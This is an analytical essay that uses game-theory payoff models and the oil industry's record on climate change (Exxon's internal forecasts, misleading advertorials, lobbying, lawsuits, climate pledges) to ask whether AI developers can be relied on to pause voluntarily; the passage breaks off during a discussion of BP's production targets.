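# Industries that did not stop known harms, and whether AI developers can be relied on to halt voluntarily

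## What counts as a known harm, and what kinds of halt are possible

Whether a firm will voluntarily stop when it learns that its product does grave damage is a familiar question from the history of fuels, cigarettes and chemicals. It now applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models, several of which have promised in writing to stop if their systems become too dangerous. A firm can have excellent evidence of damage and still do better by carrying on, because most of the damage falls on other people and a rival may take over whatever business the firm gives up. A simple calculation shows how strong those two pressures have to be before a halt becomes unlikely.

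### Known harm and externality

A harm counts as known if the firm itself had good evidence of it at the time. This excludes damage that became clear only in hindsight. Good evidence can fall short of proof. For example, an internal study that finds a probable link between a product and a serious disease is good evidence, even if scientists still dispute the size of the effect. A firm whose own scientists accept such a finding knows of the harm, even if it says nothing or disputes the finding in public.

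An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who do not profit from it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund introduction, gives the traditional example of a polluter who considers the direct costs and profits of production but ignores the neighbours' medical bills. Because the private cost of each unit is lower than its social cost, which is the total cost to everyone, the polluter produces too much. Helbling considered greenhouse gases, which come mainly from fossil fuels, the most pressing example.

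The difficult cases are harms that a firm knows about and that are largely external. If a known harm falls mostly on the firm itself, the firm has every reason to stop. A harm can also be external without the firm knowing about it.

### Halts, slowdowns and safeguards

A voluntary halt means stopping or suspending an activity when no law or court order requires it. The firm's motive doesn't matter, so a firm that stops because it fears lawsuits or a boycott has still stopped voluntarily. A halt is unilateral if the firm's rivals continue, and coordinated if all the main firms stop together, by agreement or under a common rule. If that rule is a statute, the halt is no longer voluntary.

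Firms can also make a conditional promise, which is a public commitment to stop if specified evidence or a specified danger appears. A firm gives up little when it makes such a promise. Other proposals make the halt depend on what rivals do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one AI developer stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. He denies that a conditional pause is simply easier to ask of a company than an outright one, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about a strategic situation, which he thinks companies tend not to do.

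A halt stops an activity entirely, a slowdown reduces its rate or growth, and a safeguard makes each unit of the activity less harmful without changing the rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes investment in risk prevention from "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. He expects that progress under pacing would still seem fast. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also distinguishes safeguards and testing from a developer's willingness or obligation to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Holding back one model is a much smaller step than halting development.

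### Two firms that share a harm

Suppose two firms make the same product. Each earns 10 from one unit of output, and each unit does 100 of harm to society. Each firm itself bears *s* of that harm for every unit either firm produces. For instance, its staff may breathe the same air as everyone else, or a disaster might end its business too. If one firm stops, its rival's output rises from 1 unit to 1.6, because some of its customers switch to the rival and the rest go without. Replacement, the share of a halted firm's output that rivals take over, is 60% here.

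If both firms continue, they make 2 units in total and each gets 10 − 2*s*. If only one stops, it earns nothing but is still harmed by its rival's output, so it gets −1.6*s* while the rival gets 16 − 1.6*s*. If both stop, each gets 0.

| | Both continue (each) | Stops alone | Continues alone | Both stop (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any *s* | 10 − 2*s* | −1.6*s* | 16 − 1.6*s* | 0 |
| *s* = 2 | 6 | −3.2 | 12.8 | 0 |
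| *s* = 8 | −6 | −12.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| *s* = 12 | −14 | −19.2 | −3.2 | 0 |

None of these payoffs includes the figure of 100. Anything a firm discovers about the damage its product does changes the calculation only to the extent that it changes *s*.

The firms do better halting together than producing together when 0 exceeds 10 − 2*s*, so when *s* is above 5. A firm whose rival has stopped will stop too when 0 exceeds 16 − 1.6*s*, so when *s* is above 10. A firm whose rival carries on will stop when −1.6*s* exceeds 10 − 2*s*, so when *s* is above 25.

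When *s* is below 5, neither firm wants any kind of halt. At *s* = 2, each firm makes 6 when both continue and would lose from an agreement to stop, even if both were certain to keep it. Meanwhile, society suffers 200 in harm for 20 in earnings. Better communication between the firms would not change this, because distrust is not why they continue.

When *s* is between 5 and 10, both firms would be better off if both stopped, but each does better individually by continuing. At *s* = 8, each firm loses 6 if both continue and nothing if both stop. But a firm whose rival stops gets 3.2 by continuing, and a firm whose rival continues loses 6 by continuing and 12.8 by stopping. Continuing is better in either case, so both continue. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by an ordering of four payoffs: the temptation to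 continue alone (3.2 here) exceeds the reward for both stopping (0), which exceeds the result when both continue (−6), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for stopping alone (−12.8). Both firms would willingly sign an agreement to stop, but each would have a reason to break it unless someone enforced it.

When *s* is between 10 and 25, a firm is no longer tempted to continue if its rival stops, but it may doubt that the rival will. At *s* = 12, a firm whose rival has stopped would lose 3.2 by continuing, so it prefers to stop as well. If the rival continues, the firm would lose 19.2 by stopping and only 14 by continuing. Each firm therefore stops if it is sure that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need each other to bring down a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, both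 firms stopping and both continuing, and both firms prefer the first.

The firms may still end up in the worse outcome. At *s* = 12, a firm that stops gains 3.2 if its rival also stops and loses 5.2 if it doesn't, so stopping is worthwhile only if the firm thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to stop. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, should continue. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test for which choice is safer, continuing remains safer until *s* reaches 13.

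Irving's temporary pause makes most sense in this range. At *s* = 12, a firm that stops alone for one period gives up 5.2. If the rival follows, the firm's position improves from −14 to 0 for as long as the joint halt lasts. Even if that is only one period, the attempt would be worthwhile if the rival had a better than roughly 37% chance of following. At *s* = 8, a rival that sees its competitor stop gains by carrying on, unless it has reason to fear retaliation.

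A firm stops regardless of what the other does only if *s* is above 25. The threshold is this high because of replacement. When a firm stops, it removes one unit but 0.6 of a unit comes back, so it gives up 10 to spare itself 0.4*s*. With 20% replacement the threshold would fall to 12.5, and with full replacement no value of *s* would be enough. At *s* = 25 the two firms together bear half of all the harm they do, a much larger share than in the usual externality.

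Replacement also limits how much a unilateral halt reduces harm to everybody else. Two units cause 200 of harm, and after one firm stops, the remaining 1.6 units cause 160. The firm has given up all its income to remove a fifth of the harm. If it had instead halved the harm of each unit it made and kept its customers, the total would have fallen to 150. If both firms stop, the harm falls to 0.

Models of AI races that start from different assumptions show much the same pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose safe or unsafe development, and an unsafe player risks losing everything. When that risk is below about 0.515, only joint unsafe play is stable. Between there and about 0.921, joint safety and joint unsafe play are both stable, and above that, only joint safety is. The payoffs also imply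 that both players would prefer joint safety to joint unsafe play once the risk passes roughly 0.13, so they face a prisoner's dilemma between that point and 0.515.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two-firm example gives some reason to be wary of such fixed labels, since the same firms play one game at *s* = 8 and the other at *s* = 12. Much of the disagreement about which game AI developers are in is about how much of the danger they would bear themselves.

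Treating firms as identical also obscures the possibility that a leader and a weaker rival choose differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance. It too calculates separate thresholds for pausing when the rival pauses and for pausing alone. In some cases the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

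### What the example leaves out

The two firms know exactly what harm they do. A real firm that saw an even chance that its evidence was wrong would treat an *s* of 12 as 6, which would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues observe that decisions depend on the perceived harm from a disaster, whatever the true harm. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has the opposite effect in their model. It makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be confident of winning the race.

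Damage that arrives in thirty years counts for little today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an *s* of 12 shrinks to about 2.8, and at that level neither firm wants even a joint halt. Repeated competition makes a halt easier to sustain, because each firm can retaliate if the other breaks it. Suppose that at *s* = 8 each firm stops for as long as the other does, and resumes production for good after the first breach. The firm that breaks the halt gains 3.2 at once and then loses 6 in every later period. Keeping the halt is therefore worthwhile for any firm that values the next period at more than about 35% of the present one.

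*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capabilities run ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing (keeping capabilities in step with safety) are equilibria, and at high risk pacing is the only one. If the firms start with equal capabilities that are no further ahead than safety allows, they can sustain joint pacing whenever it pays them more than joint racing. In that case, there is no range of risk in which a prisoner's dilemma forces them to race when both would profit more from pacing.

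That result depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing. If firms can conceal their progress until they deploy it, intermediate risk may support pacing only when the delay is short enough. Likewise, in the two-firm example with *s* = 8, a firm that values each period at 90% of the one before would profit from a breach it could hide for eleven periods. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took some of society's losses into account, which amounts to a higher *s*.

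Law can change the payoffs directly. Helbling describes the tax that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, equal to the harm done to others. At *s* = 2 that would be 98 a unit, but a tax of just over 9.2 would be enough to make each firm stop, regardless of what its rival did. Ronald Coase's alternative was bargaining. The people harmed could in principle pay the firms to stop and still be much better off, since each unit costs society 100 and earns 10. Bargaining requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and shared information, and it is unlikely to work when nobody can verify that the polluter has kept the agreement.

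A good reputation rewards a firm for stopping by bringing it loyal customers or easier recruitment. To change the decision at *s* = 8, this benefit would have to be worth more than 6.8 to a firm whose rival carries on, or about two thirds of the income at stake. If a firm can gain the same reputation just by promising to halt, reputation gives it little reason to actually do so.

The example also leaves out the motives of the people who run the firms. At *s* = 2, an executive who gave harm to outsiders a quarter of the weight of harm to the firm would stop alone, and one who gave it a tenth would at least honour a joint halt. But unselfish motives do not remove the dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who each rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not. Conviction can also weigh against stopping. In the same essay that calls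 for a slower pace, Amodei explains his sense of urgency about AI's benefits partly by his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later.

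## Oil companies and global warming: what they knew and what they told the public

Burning coal, oil and gas causes the externality that Helbling considered most pressing. Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, is the company whose early knowledge of this harm is best documented. In 2015, journalists published many of Exxon's internal papers on the climate, and researchers have since compared them with the warming that followed and with what the company told newspaper readers.

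### From outside warnings to Exxon's own research

According to Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry, has known since at least the 1950s that fossil fuels might warm the planet, and the coal industry has known since at least the 1960s. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told an oil industry symposium in New York that carbon dioxide from its fuels might melt enough ice to flood coastal cities. In 1965 the Institute's president, Frank Ikard, passed on a similar warning from President Johnson's science advisers. In 1968 scientists the Institute had hired to review air pollution research told it that the damage could be severe. These warnings gave the industry reason to investigate, but they came from outsiders and contained little that was not already available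 in scientific journals.

In July 1977, Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph of projected warming from carbon dioxide, which would make the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In a 1979 internal study, Exxon staff wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, fossil fuels were raising the level of carbon dioxide, this would warm the earth's surface, and the trend would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050" (quoted in Supran and Oreskes, 2017, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*). The staff added that existing climate models were very uncertain.

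In a 1982 briefing that went to many managers, Exxon's researchers estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They saw no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun, and did not expect to detect any before 1995. But they thought some possible consequences would be catastrophic. The Antarctic ice sheet could melt, for example, which would raise the sea by about 5 metres and flood Florida and Washington. At a company conference in 1984, the Exxon scientist Henry Shaw compared Exxon's estimate with the 1.5 to 4.5°C that leading research institutions expected.

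In *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* (2026), Franta, Patakota and Rutherford used an AI agent to search more than 1,100 industry documents for evidence about coral reefs, and checked its answers against the originals. In the clearest document, a confidential assessment completed in 1986, a Shell working group explained that carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which could dissolve corals and shells. The group considered massive local die-offs "not unrealistic" and mentioned the possible disappearance of whole coral islands.

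The Exxon documents are less direct. In 1978 Black only listed, among the US Department of Energy's research questions, whether carbonates in shallow water were dissolving. Other papers from the early 1980s discuss a gas field off Indonesia that was more than 70% carbon dioxide. Exxon scientists calculated that venting this gas would create the world's largest single source of carbon dioxide. Injecting it into the sea instead would acidify about 1,000 square kilometres of water, and the gas would still reach the atmosphere within a decade. As Franta and colleagues acknowledge, injection is a different process from the slow absorption of carbon dioxide at the ocean's surface. The papers are better evidence of how Exxon used its knowledge. In 1983 an environmental manager, Alvin Natkin, advised that venting would be the hardest option to "sell", partly because of growing concern about the greenhouse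 effect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested Exxon's understanding of global warming by comparing its forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014. Twelve of these contained a usable projection of future temperatures: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. These 12 documents yielded 16 projections because some gave separate forecasts for high and low emissions. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had reproduced the other four from outside research.

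The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its year of publication to 2019, or to its final year if that came sooner. Their first test simply compared the projected and observed warming per decade. This can penalise a good climate model for a bad guess about how much fuel people would burn, so the second test measured the warming that each model produced for a given change in the earth's energy balance:

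implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts. A model that projected 1°C of warming from half that forcing, 1.85 watts, would have an implied response of 2°C per doubling.

A projection passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test, and 12 passed the second. Of the six that failed the first test, two projected too much warming and four too little. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, however many emissions scenarios it contained, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 the second. They therefore report that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate.

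They also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's typical error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. A score of 67% means the typical error was about a third as large as the error of assuming no warming. For comparison, they used an earlier assessment of 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007, and the forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988.

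| Projections | Average warming per decade | Skill, warming over time | Skill, response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by company scientists | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 they modelled themselves | | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government projections | 0.19 ± 0.03°C | 69% | 69% |
| Hansen's three scenarios, 1988 | | 38–66% | 28–81% |

The company's best projection, from a 1985 paper, scored 99% for warming over time. The worst was the earliest, from 1977, which overestimated the warming and scored 22% on that measure and −49% on the other. The projection in the 1982 briefing scored 82% but narrowly failed the test of consistency with observations. Projections with wide error bars pass that test more easily, and the two graphs that failed the first version of the test had no error bars.

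The 16 forecasts were also not all independent. Seven came from one model that Exxon scientists used in 1985, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. Two of the company's 16 are also among the 18 outside projections, although Supran and colleagues found that removing them made almost no difference.

Exxon's results agreed with those of independent scientists, and its researchers told managers so. This is stronger evidence of what the company knew than the accuracy of its forecasts, because a forecast can turn out well even if its makers had no good reason to believe it. The average uncertainty in Exxon's projections was ±21%, close to the ±16% of academic projections, and both ranges excluded zero human-caused warming. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, company scientists estimated when the warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was the year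 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. By the early 1980s, Exxon had good evidence in the sense used in section 1, although much about the size and timing of the damage was still uncertain.

### What newspaper readers were told

A 1988 internal memo set out Exxon's public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Cigarette makers had used a similar strategy since the 1950s. Supran and Oreskes compared what the company said in private and in public by classifying 187 documents by whether they acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans. The public statements were 36 advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) that Mobil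 and later ExxonMobil placed in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Nine of these appeared in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set binding emission limits for industrial countries. In one, Mobil told readers that climate science was "too uncertain" to justify a plan that could "plunge economies into turmoil". In a 2000 advertorial, ExxonMobil used a graph of past sea temperatures by the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. Keigwin called this use of his data "very misleading" because the data covered only part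 of the Atlantic.

Supran and Oreskes reached the 80% figure for internal documents by treating doubts about whether warming was happening as reasonable until 1990, and doubts about whether humans were causing it as reasonable until 1995, the years when the IPCC reached its conclusions. Without this allowance, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 did both and 4 expressed only doubt. A fairer summary may be that 78% of the internal documents acknowledged the problem at least in part, compared with 19% of the advertorials. The gap is still large, but Exxon's managers were reading about a probable danger with many open questions, and the advertorials mostly left out the danger.

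The comparison is also complicated because nearly all the internal documents were written before 1990 and most of the advertorials expressing doubt appeared later, so the company could have changed its view in between. But its scientists' published papers still acknowledged human-caused warming in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when its advertorials were casting doubt on it. The evidence on whether the company misrepresented the seriousness of climate change is weaker. Only 10 of the peer-reviewed papers took a position on that, and the difference between the four types of document was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

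The chief executives went further than the advertorials. In 1999 Lee Raymond said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, argued in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's 1982 projection had put the temperature difference at 1.3°C.

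### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed climate research. It points to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers that its scientists have published since 1983, and says its accusers have picked out damaging statements from a much larger record. Supran and Oreskes largely agree that the company did not suppress research. They concluded that its papers and internal documents reflected the science of the time, but that its advertising misled the public.

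Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, published a response to the 2017 study in the same journal. He objected that it covered less than 3% of the advertorials available in *The New York Times* and did not clearly distinguish between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged. The second objection was serious because most of the early internal documents came from Exxon and the 1990s advertorials from Mobil, so the comparison could have shown only that two companies had different opinions.

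In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most of the missing advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. They extended the analysis to 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. They also presented a 1983 Mobil status report. Its writers noted considerable scientific uncertainty but said that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the earth by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that the sea could rise 15 to 20 feet. They warned that public concern might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". Mobil therefore knew of the danger more than a decade before its 1997 campaign.

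Swarup also relied on a critical review by the communication researcher Kimberly Neuendorf, without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for it. The payment is a reason to read the review carefully, but it does not make the criticisms wrong. Supran and Oreskes have also taken sides, advising plaintiffs in some of the climate lawsuits and supporting campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Readers can check much of their case because the internal papers and the advertorials are public.

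### Lobbying against binding limits

Oil companies also lobbied through the Global Climate Coalition, which US businesses formed in 1989. Its members included Exxon, Shell, BP, coal producers and carmakers. It opposed mandatory limits on emissions, above all the Kyoto Protocol. The coalition cast doubt on climate science in its campaigns, but in a 1995 primer that Mobil helped write, its own experts called the arguments against the greenhouse effect of emissions unconvincing. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition had left this passage out of the version it distributed.

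The oil industry also opposed climate policy on economic grounds. During the 1990s the American Petroleum Institute paid economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates to estimate what climate policies would cost. Benjamin Franta, a historian of the industry, has shown that these estimates counted the cost of cutting emissions but not the benefit of avoiding damage. Opponents of climate policy used them first against carbon taxes and then against the Kyoto Protocol. Even a competent cost estimate can mislead people about whether a policy is worthwhile if it leaves out the benefits.

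The industry got the result it wanted in the United States, which never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, and briefing notes for a State Department official's meeting with the Global Climate Coalition said he had done so partly because of the coalition's input. It is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made, because many senators had their own reasons for objecting. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy.

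The two-firm example in section 1 shows why companies would pay for such a campaign. A tax high enough to make both firms stop would end their income from the product, so each could spend much of that income on delaying the tax and still be better off. Even rivals that could never agree to halt together would readily fund a joint campaign, because each gains from the delay.

### Knowing, misleading and stopping

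Critics of the oil industry often treat three claims as one, namely that companies knew about global warming, that they misled the public, and that they could have prevented warming by no longer selling oil. The evidence that they knew is very strong for Exxon from about 1980, and good for Mobil and Shell from a few years later. The evidence that they misled the public is strong for Mobil and ExxonMobil, especially between 1997 and the mid-2000s. This does not show that they hid the science, which was publicly available. Hansen testified to Congress in public, and the IPCC published its first report in 1990. If academic scientists knew as much as Exxon, governments could have acted on the scientists' advice.

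The claim about stopping sales is much weaker. In a 2014 inventory, the researcher Richard Heede traced about 3% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to ExxonMobil and the companies that formed it. Even if nobody had replaced its products, a complete halt would have left nearly all emissions in place. If other producers had replaced 60% of them, as in section 1's example, a halt would have prevented little more than 1% of emissions. The share replaced in the early 1980s might have been higher, because members of the oil cartel OPEC were holding back millions of barrels a day that they could have sold instead.

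A sudden halt by every oil company would have cut emissions sharply, but it would also have left people without fuel for transport, heating and farming. Exxon had less drastic options in 1982. It could have published its forecasts prominently, supported a carbon tax that applied to all its rivals, or not campaigned against one, all without giving up its business to a competitor. The industry's record is therefore better evidence about whether companies will accept rules that bind everyone than about whether one company will stop alone. In the 1990s, the oil companies' main collective effort was to prevent binding limits, though several later set climate targets of their own.

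### The companies in court

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015 and sued it in 2018. The state argued that the company had told investors it assumed one cost for future carbon regulation but used lower figures to assess its projects. After a trial in 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil. He found that the state had not proved any misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor, and added that he was deciding a securities case, not absolving the company of its contribution to climate change. The ruling concerned ExxonMobil's accounting in the 2010s and left open whether the company had misled the public about climate science.

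States and local governments have brought more than two dozen cases that accuse oil companies of deception and seek compensation for climate damage. None had come to trial by the summer of 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. The most important now is *Suncor v. Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in 2018 for part of the cost of coping with heat, wildfires, drought and floods. Their claims include public nuisance and violation of Colorado's consumer protection law, according to a guide to the case by the environmental law blog Legal Planet. In May 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court voted 5 to 2 to let the suit proceed.

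The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which accepted the case in February 2026. It had refused to hear a similar appeal in a case from Honolulu in 2025, as Reichmann reported for Courthouse News. The companies asked the Court to decide whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of global emissions. In its order, the Court added the question of whether it has jurisdiction to hear the case at this stage.

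Much of the argument on 5 October 2026 concerned the difference between selling oil and misleading people about it. The companies portrayed the suit as an attempt by one state to regulate emissions worldwide, which they say the Constitution and the Clean Air Act forbid. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the case was about deception, not emissions. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes several justices as sceptical of the broad constitutional argument. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting states' role in interstate pollution disputes, and even Justice Elena Kagan remarked that the city's theory of injury seemed to depend on excessive emissions.

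Kagan's remark points to a difficulty for Boulder. Even if Boulder proves that the companies lied, it may also have to show how much less fuel people would have burned, or how much sooner governments would have acted, if the companies had told the truth, and the evidence about what Exxon knew in 1982 cannot establish either.

The federal government supports the companies. In February 2026, however, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. That finding was the basis for regulating the gases under the Clean Air Act. It is harder for the government to argue that the Act leaves no room for state claims if the agency no longer uses it to control these gases. The justices spent little time on this point.

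The Court had not decided the case by late October 2026. A broad ruling for the companies could end most of the pending suits. A narrower one might stop Colorado from applying its law to emissions outside the state but let the deception claims proceed, since the state could still regulate misleading marketing within its borders. If the Court finds that it lacks jurisdiction, Boulder's case will continue in Colorado. Only eight justices heard the argument, so they could also split evenly, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

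Boulder is asking for money, not for an end to oil sales. Damages would raise *s*, the share of the harm that the companies bear themselves (see section 1), but more than 40 years after Exxon's 1982 briefing. The companies told the Court that such awards could run to billions of dollars. In April 2026, two of their allies in Congress, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman, introduced a bill that would give fossil fuel companies immunity from climate liability.

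## Voluntary climate pledges by governments, oil companies and banks

Governments publicly accepted that greenhouse gases were dangerous in 1992, when more than 150 of them signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Over the next three decades, several large oil companies and most of the biggest Western banks made their own climate promises. These promises are a better test of voluntary restraint than the years of denial described in section 2, because those who made them no longer disputed the harm.

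### Governments choose their own targets

The 1992 convention committed industrial countries to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had resisted a firm limit, and the final text set no penalty for missing the aim. President Clinton adopted the aim as a national target in 1993. After the Senate rejected his proposed tax on the energy content of fuels, his plan relied mainly on voluntary programmes with industry. US emissions in 2000 were about 15% above the 1990 level.

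Emissions from industrial countries as a group did return to 1990 levels, mostly because heavy industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc, where emissions fell by more than a third. In the other industrial countries, emissions rose by about 8%. The main exceptions were Britain, which was replacing coal with North Sea gas in its power stations, and Germany, which was closing the old factories and lignite plants of the east. Both would probably have met the aim without the convention.

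The Kyoto Protocol's limits were binding, but nobody had the power to enforce them. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must set its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, submit a new one every five years, take measures towards it and report on progress. Countries have no obligation to reach their targets, and the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Negotiators accepted this weakness so that almost every country would join. The United States, for example, would have needed Senate approval for binding targets, which it was very unlikely to get. Supporters hoped that public reporting would embarrass governments that did little and reassure the others that they were not acting alone. The two firms in section 1 need the same reassurance when *s* is 12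 and each will stop only if it expects the other to.

A country can also leave the agreement with few consequences for itself. The United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which each year compares national pledges with the cuts needed, estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the latest departure would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

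### Emissions and projected warming in 2026

Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to UNEP's latest summary, reproduced at least in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

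Figures for 2026 exist only for carbon dioxide. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The true figure could range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Most of the projected decline comes from oil, after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices. Coal emissions are still rising slightly. With deforestation and peat fires included, total carbon dioxide emissions will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

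Two organisations estimate how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep their promises, and how much if they only continue their present policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's estimates. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that assesses national climate policies, published its estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

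| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their binding long-term targets | | 2.1°C |
| They do everything they have announced | | 1.9°C |

The targets for 2030 and 2035 would reduce warming by only 0.1 to 0.2°C compared with policies already in place. UNEP calculates that the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C of warming by the end of the century, after overshooting it, would require a 45% cut.

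Many of these pledges are so modest that keeping them would change little. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that countries on course to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve. A count of kept promises would therefore make the Paris system look more effective than it is. The larger reductions in the table depend on long-term targets, most of which are due around mid-century, long after the leaders who set them will have left office.

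### BP's plan to produce less oil and gas

BP made a more demanding promise. In February 2020 it announced that it aimed to reach net zero emissions by 2050, removing or offsetting whatever it still emitted. In August its chief executive, Bernard Looney, told staff that BP expected its oil and gas production to be "around 40% lower" by 2030, falling from about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019 to 1.5 million. BP also planned to increase its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year, according to Offshore's *BP targeting 40% lower oil and gas production by 2030* (2020). It would not explore for oil in new countries, but it would still spend about $9 billion a year on oil and gas.

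The plan was a slowdown, in section 1's terms, and the total cut was smaller than the headline figure. The campaign group Oil Change International (2020) noted that BP had left out its stake in the Russian oil company Rosneft. BP's share of Rosneft's output was more than a million barrels a day, so if that had stayed constant, the total reduction would have been closer to 30%.

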